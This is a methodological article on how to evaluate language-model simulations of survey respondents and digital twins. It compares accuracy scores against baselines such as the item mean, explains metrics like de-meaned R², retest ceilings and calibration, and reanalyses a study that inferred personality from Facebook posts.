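A regression handles rare combinations of characteristics better because it estimates how each characteristic relates to the answer across the whole sample, then adds up the effects. It can therefore make a prediction for a combination that only three people share. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can also capture characteristics that help predict the answer only in combination.

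A more flexible method isn't always a stronger baseline. On the General Social Survey, the logistic regression matched 62.2% of answers, the lookup table 58.9% and the random forest 58.3%. The regression also used all seven characteristics in the language models' prompts, including age, region and party, while the table used only four. A language model might beat the table because its prompt included the other three, so a regression on everything in the prompt is the safer comparison.

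Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", language models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. They gave each model eleven facts about an employee, such as age, position and sector. All 14 gave worse probability forecasts of that employee's answers than a baseline that used only how often other employees gave each answer.

A regression on the same profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. As far as a regression on 163 people could detect, the profiles contained little that helped predict individual answers, so even an excellent model might have gained little from them. The models fell below the frequencies mainly because their average forecasts differed from how employees in general answered. This is an error about the population, and the limited information in the profiles does not explain it.

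### Are these baselines fair?

Several of these baselines require human answers to the questions the model is supposed to answer. Jia and colleagues leave them out because they want to approximate a survey before anyone has run it, when nobody knows the most common answer overall or within a demographic group. They call such comparisons "oracle references rather than usable baselines". Their own baseline is the no-context run, which, like the personas, uses no human answers to those questions.

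Ahn and colleagues reply that a validation study must already have those answers, because it needs them to score the model. The item mean outscored the models in all four of their datasets. They also reviewed the literature and found six papers that support the use of simulated respondents and score predictions for each participant across several questions. None of the six, including the study by Jia and colleagues, reported an item-mean baseline.

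Jia and colleagues ask what a researcher gains from adding a persona when no survey data exist. A model that came close to the item mean without seeing any answers would be very useful for that, even if it never beat the mean. Ahn and colleagues instead ask whether a high score is evidence that a model can tell people apart. If a constant guess scores just as well, the score is not evidence of that, whether or not anyone could use the constant guess in practice.

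Ahn and colleagues make a similar distinction about one of their own comparisons. They fitted a regression to participants' records and the answers of other people, and present it as a reference, "not as a competitor on the same information", because the language model did not have other people's answers. The item mean has the same advantage. If the model is less accurate than the item mean, its accuracy can't be taken as evidence of individual fidelity, but the comparison is not a fair test of which method forecasts better.

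Jia and colleagues' results are hard to interpret because they leave out a baseline that always gives each question's most common answer. Their best persona matched 53.6% of individual answers on the panel's regular questions, and a reader can't tell whether that baseline would have done better. Their personas were also most accurate on questions where people largely agreed and for people who tended to give common answers, which is where the baseline would be most accurate too.

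An approximate item mean is often available before the full survey. The Dutch panel repeats its regular questionnaires, so the most common answer from an earlier year was already known for any repeated question. That answer would have been a usable baseline, though opinion might have changed since then.

A small pilot survey can also supply the average. If a researcher estimates the item mean from n randomly chosen people and uses it to predict someone else's answer, the expected squared error is

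σ² × (1 + 1/n)

where σ² is the variance of the answers. On the income item, with a variance of 2.01, a pilot of 20 people gives an error of 2.11, compared with 2.01 for the true mean. A pilot of just eight gives 2.26, the same as a model that always answers 2, half a point below the mean. The objection that the average is unknown is therefore strongest for populations that are hard to reach and for questions that nobody can ask yet.

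### Which baseline suits which claim

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of synthetic survey data, advises choosing the human reference data according to the intended use. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) point out in *Plausible but Not Valid* that a pilot study may only need to find the direction of an effect, while replacing human respondents requires every property of the data to be right at once.

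The most informative baseline for a claim about a population average is a small human sample. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) quantifies this comparison by estimating how many real respondents a model is equivalent to. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares estimates that combine simulated answers with a few human ones to estimates from the human answers alone. If the simulated answers don't improve the estimate, the researcher didn't need them. When there are no human answers, the only baselines left are the midpoint, older norms and the no-context run.

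For a claim about the distribution of answers, the baseline should be the pooled answers of other people. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models predicted how many units people would buy under different experimental conditions. A baseline that used the same overall human distribution for every condition came closer to the human answers than any model did, even though the models' prompts described the conditions.

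Random draws are also useful here because they have a realistic spread but contain no information about any particular person. In the Lithuanian survey, independent draws from the human answers scored 0.99 for the distribution of answers and zero for the correlations between items. They also scored 0.49 for differences between demographic groups, higher than the median language model. Since the draws ignored demographics, that part of the score is evidently a weak test of whether a model captures group differences.

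The demographic lookup table is the baseline for testing claims about group differences. Testing claims about how answers to different items are related requires something like the copula, fitted to other people's answers.

To support a claim about individuals, a model should at least be compared with the cross-fitted item mean, or with the median or mode if the score requires it. If the persona contains demographics, the comparison should also include a regression on them. If the persona also contains the person's answers to other questions, even that regression has less information than the model. For such cases, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tests two simple baselines that predict missing answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. The three language models generally did better than both, so similarity between questions does not fully explain their performance.

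## Choosing scores that an average answer cannot win

Published results on digital twins seem to contradict each other, mostly because they use different scores. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of their interview study, that simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported about 88% in *Twin-2K-500* for twins built from long survey records. But when Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on twins from the same dataset, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

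### Four people and four items

In the made-up table below, four people answer four items on a scale from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the person's answer, then a model's prediction of it.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
| Ben | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| Carla | 1 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Dan | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
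| Mean | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |

The model has a poor default because its predictions average 3 on every item, while people tend to answer low on A and B and high on C and D. But its predictions contain a lot of information about individuals. On items B, C and D, the model predicts 4 for everyone who answered above the human mean and 2 for everyone who answered below it. On item A, this pattern holds for Anna and Dan but is reversed for Ben and Carla.

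We can compare it with two predictors that have no such information. The item-mean baseline predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4 for everybody. We assume these means come from a large earlier survey, so nobody's own answer affects their prediction. The other predictor swaps Anna's real answers with Carla's and Ben's with Dan's.

| Score | Item-mean baseline | Swapped answers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
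| Correlation across items, averaged over people | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Correlation across people, averaged over items | undefined | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| De-meaned R² | undefined | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Spread ratio | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model comes last on mean absolute error and on correlation across items, even though it is the only one of the three that can tell these people apart.

### Error and correlation across items

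Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer. Every answer in the table is one point from its item mean, so the baseline's error is 1.00. The model misses by one point on fifteen answers and by three on Carla's answer to item A, for an average of 1.13. Most of this error is due to the default, because moving the model's predictions down a point on A and B and up a point on C and D would cut it to 0.25 without adding any information about anyone.

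Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues turn this error into a percentage:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The range here is 4, so the baseline scores 75% and the model 72%. Even uninformed guesses score high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, random guesses would score 67% and always guessing the midpoint would score 75%. In the 19 new studies, random answers scored 62.9% and the twins scored 74.8%.

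The correlation across items measures whether a person's higher answers fall on the items where the model predicted higher answers. The researcher correlates Anna's four answers with the model's four predictions for her, does the same for everyone else and averages the results. Using the item means as everyone's predictions scores well because nearly everyone answers higher on C and D than on A and B. Even using another person's answers as the predictions scores better than the model.

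The same thing happens in real data. Ahn and colleagues found that this correlation averaged 0.415 for the item mean and 0.350 for the twins across 1,567 participants in the new studies.

Park and colleagues used this kind of correlation for five economic games, in which participants decided how much money to give, send or contribute. The score mostly reflects which games lead people in general to hand over more money. In the revised version of the study, simulations built from demographics scored 0.56 and simulations built from interviews scored 0.48. The ranking reversed within each game, where the correlation across people averaged 0.04 for the demographic simulations and 0.11 for the interview simulations. Both were weak compared with the 0.44 correlation between participants' own choices two weeks apart.

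Their personality results show that a high correlation can be uninformative. The demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 across each person's scores on five broad traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from giving everyone the sample's average scores.

### Correlation across people

A researcher can test whether a model tells people apart by correlating its predictions with the actual answers across people, one item at a time. The item mean is the same for everyone, so its correlation is undefined and in practice counts as zero. A model's default doesn't affect the score, because adding a constant to every prediction for an item leaves the correlation unchanged. The model in the example scores 0 on item A and 1 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.75.

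As with the item mean, the researcher has to compute this correlation among people who saw the same version of the question. Otherwise a model can get a positive correlation just by responding to the version, which may be why Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.08 even for an empty persona.

De-meaned R² combines all the items into a single number. For person p and item i, let y be the answer, ŷ the prediction and m the human item mean:

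d(p,i) = y(p,i) − m(i)

d̂(p,i) = ŷ(p,i) − m(i)

de-meaned R² = [correlation of d and d̂ over all person-item pairs]²

On item A, Anna's deviation is 3 − 2 = +1 and her predicted deviation is 4 − 2 = +2. Over all sixteen pairs, the correlation is 0.53 and its square is 0.28. When items have different scales, the researcher first converts every answer to a 0 to 100 scale, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes 75.

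Subtracting the human mean from the predictions leaves the model's default errors in the score. If the researcher subtracts the model's own item means instead, the example's score doubles to 0.56. For the new studies, Ahn and colleagues report 4.44% with human means and 5.70% with the model's own. The difference is how much a poor default lowers the score, and in this case most of the weakness has other causes. A de-meaned R² of 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, close to the average of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found when they measured each outcome separately.

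De-meaned R² is the same whether the predicted deviations are the right size or ten times too small. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so a model that got everyone exactly backwards would score 100%. The plain correlation is therefore worth reporting as well.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers to an item divided by that of the human answers. The item-mean baseline scores 0, so it is easy to detect. The swapped answers score a perfect 1, as would any random reshuffling of real answers. The ratio shows whether simulated answers are as varied as a population's, but not whether each answer was assigned to the right person.

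Deviations make no sense for questions whose options have no order, such as religious affiliation. Cohen's kappa can replace the correlation there:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of predictions that would match the answers if the two were unrelated but each kept its overall frequencies. If a predictor gives everyone the same option, its observed agreement equals its chance agreement, so its kappa is 0. On survey questions about facts and behaviour, Park and colleagues' demographic simulations matched 65% of answers with a kappa of 0.08, and their interview simulations matched 80% with a kappa of 0.46. The demographic simulations captured almost no information about individuals, while the interview simulations captured a good deal with accuracy 15 percentage points higher.

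### Reassigning the predictions

A small positive correlation might be luck, or a side effect of how the researcher pooled the items. The reassignment test checks for this by giving the predictions to the wrong people:

1. Compute the correlation with each prediction matched to its own person.
2. Shuffle the people, so that each person receives the full set of predictions made for someone else. (By chance, a few may get their own back.)
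3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat many times and count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original.

If k of N shuffles do as well as the original, the p-value is (k + 1) ÷ (N + 1).

Shuffling an item's predictions among respondents keeps the average and spread of those predictions the same. It only breaks the match between people and predictions, so any drop in the score must come from losing that match.

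With four people there are 24 possible arrangements. The correct one gives the highest correlation, 0.53, and the average over all 24 is exactly zero. The lowest, −0.53, comes from swapping Anna's predictions with Ben's and Carla's with Dan's. Squaring the correlations would make this arrangement look as good as the correct one. Even a perfect model can do no better than first place among the 24, which would happen by luck one time in 24, so a real test needs many more people.

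Ahn and colleagues ran 10,000 shuffles within the new studies. The de-meaned R² was 4.44% with the correct matching, whereas after shuffling it averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%. The twins' answers therefore contained a little information about the particular people they represented.

A model that used only demographics would also pass this test, because shuffling usually gives a person the predictions made for someone in a different group. To test for information beyond demographics, a researcher could shuffle only among people with the same demographic profile. If the correlation then stayed the same, the model would have been predicting the group's answers rather than each person's.

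### The retest ceiling

Whether 4.44% is poor depends on how much of a person's deviation anyone could predict. Call the stable part of a deviation s and the noise e:

d = s + e

When the same people answer twice, the noise differs each time. If it is unrelated between the two occasions, only the stable part contributes to the correlation between their deviations:

retest correlation = Var(s) ÷ [Var(s) + Var(e)]

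No predictor can anticipate the noise, so the best possible prediction of d is s. The squared correlation between d and s is

Var(s)² ÷ (Var(s) × [Var(s) + Var(e)]) = Var(s) ÷ [Var(s) + Var(e)]

The highest de-meaned R² that any predictor can reach, called the retest ceiling, equals the unsquared retest correlation. In Twin-2K-500 the ceiling is 61.2%, and the twins' de-meaned R² on the repeated questions was 5.28%, about 9% of that ceiling.

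People's own earlier answers do not reach this ceiling because they also contain noise. Their squared correlation with later answers is 0.612², or about 37%. A model that captured the stable part perfectly would predict people's later answers better than their earlier answers do, so a score of "100% of retest accuracy" is impressive but not the maximum.

Researchers can also correct a correlation for noise, using a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

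corrected correlation = correlation ÷ √(human retest correlation × model retest correlation)

On survey items with ordered answers, the answers from Park and colleagues' interview simulations had a correlation of 0.57 with the participants' answers across people. The retest correlation was 0.76 for the participants and 0.99 for the simulations, since the model nearly always gave the same answer twice. Correcting for both raises the 0.57 to 0.66, so inconsistency in the participants' own answers explains some of the gap from a perfect correlation, but not most of it.

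The ceiling depends on the time between the two surveys. Real changes of opinion lower the retest correlation when the gap is long, and people may remember their earlier answers when it is short, which raises the correlation. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used surveys two years apart and separated real change from error. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81, while Hout and Hastings's estimates averaged 0.73. The two-week figure therefore probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, making the simulations look slightly worse than they are.

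### What the headline figures mean

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's retest accuracy has the same problem as using accuracy itself, because random guessing still scores above zero. In Toubia and colleagues' data, accuracy was 71.72% for the twins, 81.72% for people's own retest and 59.17% for random guessing. The twins' 88% of retest accuracy should therefore be compared with the 72% that random guessing reaches.

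A harder baseline to beat is the item mean, which predicts that everyone will give the average answer to each question. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and found that this baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. Most of what looked like individual prediction could therefore have come from knowing how people usually answer.

A more informative figure is how far the model gets from the baseline towards people's own consistency:

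share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

The table applies this to the reconstruction and to Park and colleagues' revised results, which come from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The General Social Survey baseline is the sample's most common answer.

| | Baseline | Model | Retest | Model ÷ retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, survey records | 75.56% | 72.65% | 81.63% | 89% | −48% |
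| General Social Survey, interviews | 59.3% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 87% | 50% |
| General Social Survey, interviews and surveys | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |

Accuracy divided by retest accuracy is almost the same for the Twin-2K-500 twins (89%) and the interview simulations (87%). But the twins did worse than a baseline that gives everyone the same answer to a question, while the interview simulations got halfway from that baseline to people's own consistency. The original 85% ratio came from an accuracy of 68.85% and a retest accuracy of 81.25%, with an older model, GPT-4o, and slightly more questions. That result probably also reflected real information about individuals, but the ratio could not show this.

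The two studies also asked about different things. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which covers opinions and facts about people's lives. Toubia and colleagues held back questions for testing that were mostly classic judgement experiments and decisions about buying products. Park and colleagues' success did not extend to their own economic games, where no simulation had a smaller error than the sample mean.

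The results of Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues conflict much less than they seem to. The twins were about equally weak at telling people apart on the original questions and in the new studies, with de-meaned R² of 5.28% and 4.44%. Toubia and colleagues used a score on which the item mean does well, while Peng and colleagues also used one on which it can't do well.

The twins' answers contained some information about individuals, since 5.28% is above zero, even though their share of the gap was negative. As with the model in the four-person example, their errors about the average answer outweighed what they got right about each person.

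### Narrow answers and errors at the extremes

Good predictions vary less than real answers because they are pulled towards the mean. The correlation between predictions and real answers determines how much less they vary and how large the errors should be for people with unusual views.

A predictor is well calibrated if, among all the people who receive a particular prediction, the real answers average out to that prediction. For instance, if it predicts 2.75 for a hundred people, their answers should average 2.75. Write each answer as the prediction plus an error:

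y = ŷ + u

Calibration means that u averages zero at every value of ŷ, so u and ŷ are uncorrelated. The covariance of y and ŷ is then just the variance of ŷ. If r is the correlation between answers and predictions, and σ stands for standard deviation,

r = Cov(y, ŷ) ÷ (σ_y × σ_ŷ) = σ_ŷ² ÷ (σ_y × σ_ŷ) = σ_ŷ ÷ σ_y

For a well-calibrated predictor, the spread ratio (the standard deviation of its predictions divided by that of the human answers) equals its correlation with the human answers. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore have half the human spread. Even one that captured all the stable differences in Twin-2K-500 would have a correlation of √0.612, or about 0.78, and so 78% of the human spread.

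The errors at the extremes follow from the same covariance. If the relationship is a straight line, as it is for normal distributions, the slope of the predictions against the real answers is

Cov(y, ŷ) ÷ σ_y² = σ_ŷ² ÷ σ_y² = r²

For people whose answers are z standard deviations from the mean, the average prediction is only r² × z standard deviations from it. The predictions fall short by (1 − r²) × z on average. Adding the scatter of predictions around that average gives the expected squared error, in units of the human variance:

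(1 − r²) × [r² + (1 − r²) × z²]

The error grows with z² unless r is exactly 1. The table takes square roots to give a typical error in human standard deviations.

| Correlation | Correct spread ratio | Average prediction for people 2 SD above the mean | Typical error for people at the mean | Typical error for people 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 SD above | 0.20 | 1.93 |
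| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 SD above | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 SD above | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Breaking errors down by people's real scores, as Di Cursi and colleagues do by quartile, will therefore show larger errors in the outer groups even if nothing is wrong with the predictions. Ahn and colleagues plot the twins' average deviation against the human deviation and get a nearly flat line. The line shows that the twins capture little of the human deviation, but a well-calibrated predictor with the same correlation would produce an even flatter line.

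To find a real fault, the researcher should group people by prediction instead and check whether their answers average out to it. A quick version is the slope of the real deviations against the predicted ones:

calibration slope = r ÷ spread ratio

A slope of 1 is correct. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average, and a slope below 1 means they are too far from it. In the 19 new studies, the correlation was about 0.21 and the median spread ratio was 0.63, which gives a slope of roughly 0.33. When a twin's answer was three points above the average, the real person's answer was typically about one point above. On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, the slope was about 0.4. These figures are rough because they combine a correlation pooled over all items with the median ratio for single items.

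The twins' answers were less spread out than people's, but still about three times as spread out as their accuracy justified. Part of the excess spread may come from the format, since a model that must choose one option can't answer 2.75. Widening the spread to match people's would have made the predictions worse unless the model also used better information about each person.

Researchers can also judge a narrow spread by comparing it with that of a trained model given the same information. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict a person's answer to each survey question from their other answers and demographics. The trees' predictions had 0.85 of the human spread, similar to the 0.83 to 0.87 of simulations built from interviews, surveys or both. Simulations built only from demographics had a much lower ratio, 0.70, but they also had less information than the trees. When Park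 and colleagues trained a language model on participants' real answers and gave it only their demographics, its ratio was 0.71, so a ratio of about 0.7 may be what demographics support.

A model can match the full spread of human answers by drawing each person's answer at random from the right distribution for that person, but the random draws add noise and lower the correlation with people's actual answers from r to r², for example from 0.5 to 0.25. Ahn and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main results on the new studies to keep sampling noise from lowering the score. Averaging several runs for each person would also reduce the noise.

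A score based on calibration alone also fails to rule out average answers, because giving everyone the population's own distribution of answers is perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues had their simulations state probabilities for each answer, and the demographic simulations were the best calibrated of the three types tested. But on resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate different outcomes, the demographic simulations scored 0.062, barely above the 0.057 from giving everyone the sample's distribution. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys scored 0.102.

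## A full test on a personality questionnaire

Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's Facebook posts. They reported their results in enough detail to check how much of the accuracy could have come from guessing the same answers for everyone.

The posts come from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took personality tests and could share their data with researchers. The developers withdrew the full dataset around 2018 amid privacy concerns, but posts and scores from 250 users are still public. Di Cursi and colleagues kept the 125 users with at least 25 posts and joined each person's posts into one document, with a median length of 867 words.

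The BFI-2 measures the "Big Five" traits: openness (to new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Each trait has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so their ratings are subtracted from 6. For example, the agreeableness statements include "I am helpful and unselfish with others" and the reversed "I can be cold and uncaring". The trait score is the average of the 12 results.

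The BFI-2 dates from 2017, and the users had taken an older Big Five test. The researchers could therefore compare trait scores but not answers to individual statements. Some of the models' error may also come from differences between the two questionnaires.

The models were GPT-4 and three small open models: Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each filled in the questionnaire with and without the posts, answering the 60 statements either all in one prompt or in separate prompts. The baselines were the midpoint of the scale, the mean from published norms, and a random draw from those norms.

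### What the posts added on average

Without posts, the prompt is the same for every user, so the model gives everyone practically the same score on a trait, and its error is that of a constant guess. The last column of the table is an estimate of the smallest error any constant guess could have, which is 0.80 times the standard deviation of the users' scores if the scores are normally distributed.

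| Trait and format | Model | Error without posts | Error with posts | Best constant (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, one statement at a time | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Openness, one statement at a time | Gemma | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, one statement at a time | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness, all at once | Llama | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Extraversion, all at once | Mistral | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
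| Neuroticism, all at once | Gemma | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

On openness, GPT-4 and Gemma did much better with posts than the random draw, which had an error of 0.68. But Gemma and Llama both reached 0.47 without any posts. That is slightly below the estimated minimum, so the real scores can't be exactly normal. The pattern was the same on neuroticism, where Gemma's error with posts was 0.65, well below the draw's 0.97, but its error without them was 0.63.

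The posts made the biggest difference for Llama on agreeableness, cutting its error from 1.33 to 0.68. An error of 1.33 means Llama's default was about 1.3 points from the users' typical score. Giving everyone the typical score would have reduced the error to about 0.52, so the posts could have produced the whole improvement just by moving Llama's answers closer to that score. Without posts, Mistral had an error of 0.54 on the same trait when it saw one statement at a time.

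In the table, no model given posts has a lower error than a good constant guess. A correlation across users would have shown whether the posts still helped the models tell people apart. Di Cursi and colleagues preferred error measures, arguing that correlations can look weak when scores cover a narrow range. That is a fair concern, but the errors here are hard to interpret because so much of them comes from the models' defaults.

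Data from Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) may help explain why the defaults did so well against the norms. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, they gave three OpenAI models an older version of the questionnaire 20 times each, with no persona. They also list the norms that Di Cursi and colleagues used, on the same five-point scale. They did not test GPT-4, but they did test GPT-4o, a close relative.

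| Trait | Norm mean | Facebook users' median | GPT-4o's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 3.45 | 4.12 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.40 | 3.15 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 3.75 | 4.27 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 2.60 | 1.98 |

GPT-4o's answers describe someone unusually open, diligent, kind and calm. The Facebook users were also more open and less neurotic than the norms, so on those two traits a flattering default differs from the norms in the same direction as the sample. Such a default can have a lower error than the draw without being very close to the users' scores. On neuroticism, a default of 1.98 is further from the users' median than the norm mean is, but giving everyone that score would have an error of about 0.8, compared with 0.97 for the draw.

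### People with high and low scores

Di Cursi and colleagues then split the users on each trait into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. When GPT-4 received posts and one statement at a time, its average error on openness was 0.50, but the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The researchers conclude that language models struggle to replicate extreme personalities.

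Even a well-calibrated predictor has larger errors at the extremes when users are grouped by their real scores, so such errors are not evidence of a fault. But we can compare GPT-4's errors with those of a model that gives every user the same openness score, say 4.6. If the real scores are normally distributed around 4.25 but can't exceed 5, that model's errors in the three groups would be about 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3. GPT-4 did only slightly better, even though it had 867 words about a typical user.

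Adding a model's average errors in the lowest and highest groups shows whether it has done more than give everyone the same score. When a constant score lies between the two groups, moving it towards one takes it equally far from the other, so its two errors add up to the distance between the groups' average scores. On openness, that distance is about 1.4 points by the same estimate, and GPT-4's two errors add up to 1.3, so its low error among very open people mostly comes from giving everyone high scores.

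A model can reduce both errors together only by giving higher scores to people who really score higher. Di Cursi and colleagues found only a few possible cases of this when models were given users' posts. When GPT-4 answered all the statements at once, its answers on agreeableness improved on its default in more than one group, most clearly among the least agreeable users. On conscientiousness, Llama's and Mistral's results differed from both their defaults and the random draw in parts of the range. These are the study's best signs that the posts gave the models information about individuals, though an improvement in just one group could also come from giving everyone a single score that happens to suit that group better.

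### Giving the model the right answer

A model given the posts could fail because it can't infer personality from them, or because it can't turn what it infers into questionnaire answers. To test the second possibility, the researchers removed the posts and gave each model the user's five real trait scores. In principle, the error could then be almost zero. If a user's extraversion is 4.5, the model can match it with six answers worth 5 and six worth 4, after allowing for the reversed statements.

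Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and only on extraversion and neuroticism, where its errors were below the baselines in all three groups. A constant can't do that, because any constant that beats the norm mean at one end does worse at the other. GPT-4's advantage was less consistent on the remaining traits. The open models were often competitive in the middle group but stayed close to the baselines at one or both ends.

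Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had also asked GPT-4 to play real people from their Big Five profiles. GPT-4's scores correlated above 0.90 with the real ones, according to a summary by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*. The two findings are compatible, because if a model exaggerates every profile by the same proportion, the correlation stays perfect while the errors grow, especially for people with extreme scores.

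The open models' weak results with real scores make their results with posts harder to interpret. The models may have inferred something about the users from the posts but failed to reflect it in their answers to the 60 statements. Asking them for the trait scores directly would have been a useful check.

### Does more text help?

If posts contain information about personality, models should predict it better from longer documents. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasingly large portions of the six longest documents, and gave all four models portions of the longest one. The errors did not fall steadily as the portions grew. GPT-4's were fairly stable, the open models' fluctuated, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words.

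Six people are too few to show that extra text doesn't help. Better evidence reduces error on average across many people, but it can easily increase the error for one of them. If a user's real score equals the model's default, the error starts at zero and any change in the model's estimate increases it.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used a much larger sample of interviews, in which 518 American adults talked about recent experiences in their lives. They had GPT-4o mini score the Big Five from 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens or the whole transcript. With 100 tokens, the correlation with people's own scores was below 0.06 for most traits. With 1,000 tokens, it reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and using the full transcript did not improve the results further.

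Root mean squared error, however, which penalizes large misses more heavily, generally rose with longer text. The model's scores ranked people by agreeableness slightly better, but they were also further from people's own scores. A researcher who looked only at error would have concluded that the text was harmful.

### How far the results reach

The runs with and without posts also give the model different roles, a flaw that affects every improvement in the first table. With posts, the model is told to be a "digital twin" of their author, while without them it is told to answer "about yourself". Llama's 1.33 may therefore come from an assistant describing itself. A prompt about an unknown Facebook user would be a better control.

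Another check would be to reassign the predictions among the users. This would preserve the role, text length and general Facebook style, and it would need no new model runs.

The prompts also let models answer "NA" when they had too little information. That is sensible for a real application, but it can complicate the comparison, because the set of statements a model answers may differ depending on whether it is given posts.

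GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the open models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), so the study is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can infer from posts. Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer commercial models may do better. The public copy of the dataset contains both posts and scores, so the models may have seen the answers in training. That would have helped them, so it can't explain their weak results.

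A random draw is a weak baseline for older and newer models alike, so beating it would not show that a newer model had personalized its answers. The study gives good evidence that GPT-4 could express a known profile on two traits, but it does not establish that models fail specifically on extreme personalities or that more text is useless.

### Other tests of personality from text

*BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger baseline on the same 60-item questionnaire, which predicts the average score in the training data for every student. The data were 5,810 essays in which American students wrote down whatever came to mind, along with the students' own answers to the questionnaire. The method converts each sentence of an essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gives more weight to sentences that resemble the questionnaire's statements, and trains a small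 network to predict the score.

| Trait | Error of the training average | Error of the trained model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.520 | 0.503 | 3% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.550 | 0.538 | 2% |
| Extraversion | 0.587 | 0.564 | 4% |
| Agreeableness | 0.490 | 0.480 | 2% |
| Neuroticism | 0.652 | 0.608 | 7% |

Even moderately informative predictions lower average error only slightly, so small reductions like these can still be meaningful. For a well-calibrated predictor and normally distributed scores, the error is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone, where r is the correlation between predictions and real scores. By that formula, the reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.20 to 0.36. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites similar correlations, 0.29 to 0.33, from an earlier study in which language models read Facebook posts without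 any training for the task.

By the same formula, even a perfectly calibrated model with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the average error by only 4.6%, or about 0.03 points for a trait with a standard deviation of 0.7. With 125 people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02 points, so Di Cursi and colleagues could have missed a real benefit of this size. Running each prompt five times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from which people are in the sample.

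A model's scores can also have low error without containing any information about individuals. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 on the same interviews that Zhu, Jin and Coifman used. Its average error on openness was only 0.43, but the correlation between its scores and people's own was −0.06. No method they tried reached a correlation of 0.26 on any trait.

The problem remains when people are sorted into "high" and "low". In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had tested the same four models and a fifth on such labels. In that study, 176 of the 250 Facebook users with a label for openness counted as high, so always answering "high" would be right 70% of the time. Longer prompts that described the traits made the models more likely to say a trait was present, which would raise their accuracy on openness in this sample even if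 the models got no better at telling people apart.

Text seems to be more informative when it comes from a conversation meant to reveal personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between scores from a chat led by a language model and scores from a standard 50-item questionnaire, so the chats contained information about the individuals.

That information may not help to predict anything else. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked them 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts. In the run without a transcript, the researchers asked the model how an ordinary respondent would answer, which avoids having it describe itself.

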